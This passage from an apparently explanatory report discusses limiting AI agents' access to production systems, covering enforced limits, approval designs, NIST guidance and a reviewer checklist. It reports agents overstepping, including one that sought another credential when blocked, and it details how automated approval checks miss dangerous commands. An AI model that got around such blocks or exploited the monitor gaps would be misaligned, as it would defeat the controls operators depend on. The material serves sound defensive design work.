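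The floor is based on the assumption that the services need 48 servers at night. The agent could remove 12 servers before reaching it, which would take 12 hours at one an hour, longer than the ten-hour night. The agent can add servers faster because a mistake would mainly cost money. At $2 an hour each, 30 unnecessary servers would cost at most $600 by morning. The login service is off the list because engineers may need it to repair everything else.

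The company could have given the agent permission to resize the cluster directly, but that permission often also allows changing the minimum size, as it does in Amazon's autoscaling groups. The company instead keeps the minimum in the applier's settings, which the agent cannot edit.

At 02:10 the checkout service slows down, and the agent proposes a restart. The applier restarts the five copies in turn, waiting for each to become healthy, but the service stays slow. The agent proposes ten more servers, the applier adds them, and the service recovers. At 02:50 the agent proposes removing 40 servers, although it added only ten. That would leave only 30, so the applier refuses the whole request. The agent then proposes removing ten, which the applier refuses because it exceeds the hourly limit, and finally one, which the applier accepts. The other nine extra servers run until morning and cost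 about $90.

On a quieter night with 60 servers, the seventh removal, leaving 53, would be the first to need approval. The engineer's phone would show "Remove 1 server from the web cluster, leaving 53; the minimum is 48". Approval would cover only that command and expire after 15 minutes. Most nights would produce no approval requests.

On the worst night this design allows, an agent that badly misjudged the situation could, without human approval, shrink the cluster to 54 servers or enlarge it to 90, and restart services 60 times. The restarts would slow the services because each new copy starts with an empty cache, so the tenth restart in a night should page someone. No combination of permitted actions deletes data or takes a whole service offline, as long as restarting one copy at a time works as intended.

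### What official guidance requires

None of the official guidance described here is binding on private companies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on NIST to add AI to its existing incident response guidance. The result, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. They are not written for agents that run live services. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave the victims of rogue agents exposed.

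Guidance on agents' access began with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked for comments on how to distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the person it acts for, and limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It received more than 600 responses.

NIST built on these in October with the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own accountable identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and a detailed practice guide is still to come. People searching for these documents may need the term "SI agent", because a September 2026 order requires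 US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports on separate guidelines for tokens in general, which cover how long tokens last, how to cancel them and how to detect stolen ones. The guidelines concentrate on tokens that carry a cryptographic signature. Plain API keys, which are just secret strings, are outside their main scope, although they are easy to leave in a file.

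*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (New Zealand NCSC, 2026) gives the date of the joint guidance, and NIST (2026) gives the date of the token guidelines.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Booth and colleagues' concept paper | Draft, open for comment until 2 April |
| 1 May | ASD's ACSC's joint guidance | General advice |
| 27 August | Fisher's post on identity | Blog post |
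| 15 September | NIST's token guidelines | Final guidelines, written for US federal agencies and cloud providers |
| October | Practices for AI incidents | Voluntary |
| 27 October | Booth's design principles | Blog post, ahead of a practice guide |

The documents all recommend giving agents separate identities and narrow permissions, and keeping records of what they do. These recommendations come more from long practice with other software than from evidence about agents. The joint guidance, the most detailed of the documents, illustrates its advice with invented scenarios and gives no measurements of how much each control reduces accidents.

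### Who approves the agent's actions

A person could approve every command, but at ten seconds each, the 2,000 commands a day in the earlier example would take more than five and a half hours. Most people would not keep reading closely for that long. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post gave 93 per cent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. In the company's test with paid participants, however, they rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

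Users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version have a rule that allows any shell command. For production, the approval rule therefore belongs in a system that the user cannot reconfigure. The joint guidance likewise leaves the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when to ask a person.

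NIST compares the problem to people who receive so many login confirmations on their phones that they tap "yes" automatically. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent from going outside it. Claude Code's users seem to read plans more critically, rejecting 39 per cent of them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch. A flight plan also needs something like the applier to enforce it, because otherwise it is only another instruction to the agent.

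A second AI model can approve the agent's commands. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check of this kind blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. Human reviewers whose attention had lapsed caught only six of those it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to just 89.6 per cent.

The check did less well on real cases. It missed 17 per cent of the 52 commands Anthropic collected in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but accepted a vague request as permission, such as treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

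The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving something. It also does not see the results of earlier commands, so it cannot tell whether an identifier came from a search or the agent made it up. This is a serious gap for infrastructure, where a harmful command may differ from a harmless one only in the identifier. A fixed list of allowed targets, like the applier's, guards against this.

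In the earlier example, an agent took a wrong destructive step about every ten days. If a person caught 5 per cent of these steps, one would still get through every ten and a half days. An automatic check that missed 17 per cent would let one through about every 59 days, but it would also wrongly block 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands, or eight a day.

Anthropic's check has two stages. The first, used alone, misses 6.6 per cent of the commands it should block, but it also blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary commands. For an agent that runs 2,000 commands a day, that would be 170 false alarms. If only 40 of those commands touched production, a company could apply a similarly strict check to those 40 alone and expect three or four false alarms a day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic check for all his coding but goes back to reviewing each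 action when the work affects other teams.

Another option is to give the agent write access only during emergencies. If a company has 30 incidents a year and each lasts an hour, the agent can change production for 30 of the year's 8,760 hours. This is risky because the agent then acts only when the system is already behaving strangely, and there is little record of the agent's work to judge it by, though drills can supply some. A person or the alerting system also has to declare the emergency, because an agent that could declare one would in effect have permanent access.

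These choices work best together. Fixed limits are enough for actions that staff can easily undo, a second model can check those with wider effects, and a person should approve the few that nobody can undo. An engineer who gets two requests a week from the applier will probably read both. The joint guidance similarly recommends approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high.

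### The case for broad access

At night, an agent with broad permissions could start a repair within a minute, while an engineer has to wake up, log in and work out what is happening. Engineers also get tired, whereas an agent's performance does not depend on the hour. GitLab's engineer had already planned to stop for the night when the replication problem that ended in the deletion began.

Narrow access can also prevent an agent from fixing an outage. Long outages often come from faults nobody predicted, so nobody will have listed the fixes among the agent's permitted actions. Cloudflare's staff, for example, needed a team with deeper access to switch R2 back on in February 2025. An agent without the permission it needs may stop or, as at PocketOS, look for another credential. Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that constant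 prompts had been pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

The measured benefits are for writing software. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of the automatic mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Users choose the mode themselves, and more productive engineers may be more likely to choose it. One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning. Neither example involves repairing a live service, and Anthropic's posts give no figures for how much agents shorten outages.

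Suppose a company has 30 night-time incidents a year, and an agent with broad access ends each one 25 minutes sooner, saving 12.5 hours of outage a year. If restarting services and adding servers would fix 24 of the 30, a narrow credential like the one in the worked case would save 10 of those hours, and broad access would save only 2.5 more. If broad access also led to an accident like GitLab's, with an 18-hour outage, more than about once every seven years, the company would have more outage time than with the narrow credential.

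Much of a long repair is diagnosis, which needs only read access. Rogers spent about 14 hours of its 26-hour outage finding the cause. An agent with broad read access and narrow write access could have its findings ready when the engineer logs in, keeping much of the time savings of broader write access.

The calculation is different for a company with nobody on call. An outage that starts at midnight may last until morning, so an agent that ends five such outages a year seven hours early saves 35 hours of downtime. Broad access might then be reasonable if the agent cannot reach the backups and staff have recently restored one. An agent's mistake does much less damage when staff can restore the database in an hour.

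### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for evidence with each answer, because staff may describe the access they intended to give.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Why does this task need production? | What went wrong when somebody tried it on a copy or with a script |
| Whose identity does the agent use? | A log entry showing the agent's own name and who started its task |
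| What can its credential change or delete? | A list from the provider's permission system, not from the prompt |
| When does the credential expire? | An expired credential that the system refuses |
| What other credentials can the agent reach? | The result of a search from the agent's own account |
| Who can change its limits or approve its proposals? | A test in which the agent's account tries both and fails |
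| What stops an oversized command? | A refusal in the receiving system's log, from a test this quarter |
| What is the worst night this access allows? | A written estimate, and the date of the last successful restore |
| What record justified the latest widening? | The number of proposals for that action, made with the current model |

Several signs suggest that an agent's access is already too wide:

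- The same credential works in both staging and production.
- Two agents share a credential, or an engineer's name appears beside commands the engineer did not run.
- The agent has used only a few of its permissions in the past month.
- The log contains no refusals. Either the agent has never asked for too much, or the limits aren't working.
- The agent can delete backups or logs, or edit its own permissions.
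- Staff answer questions about what the agent can do by quoting its instructions.
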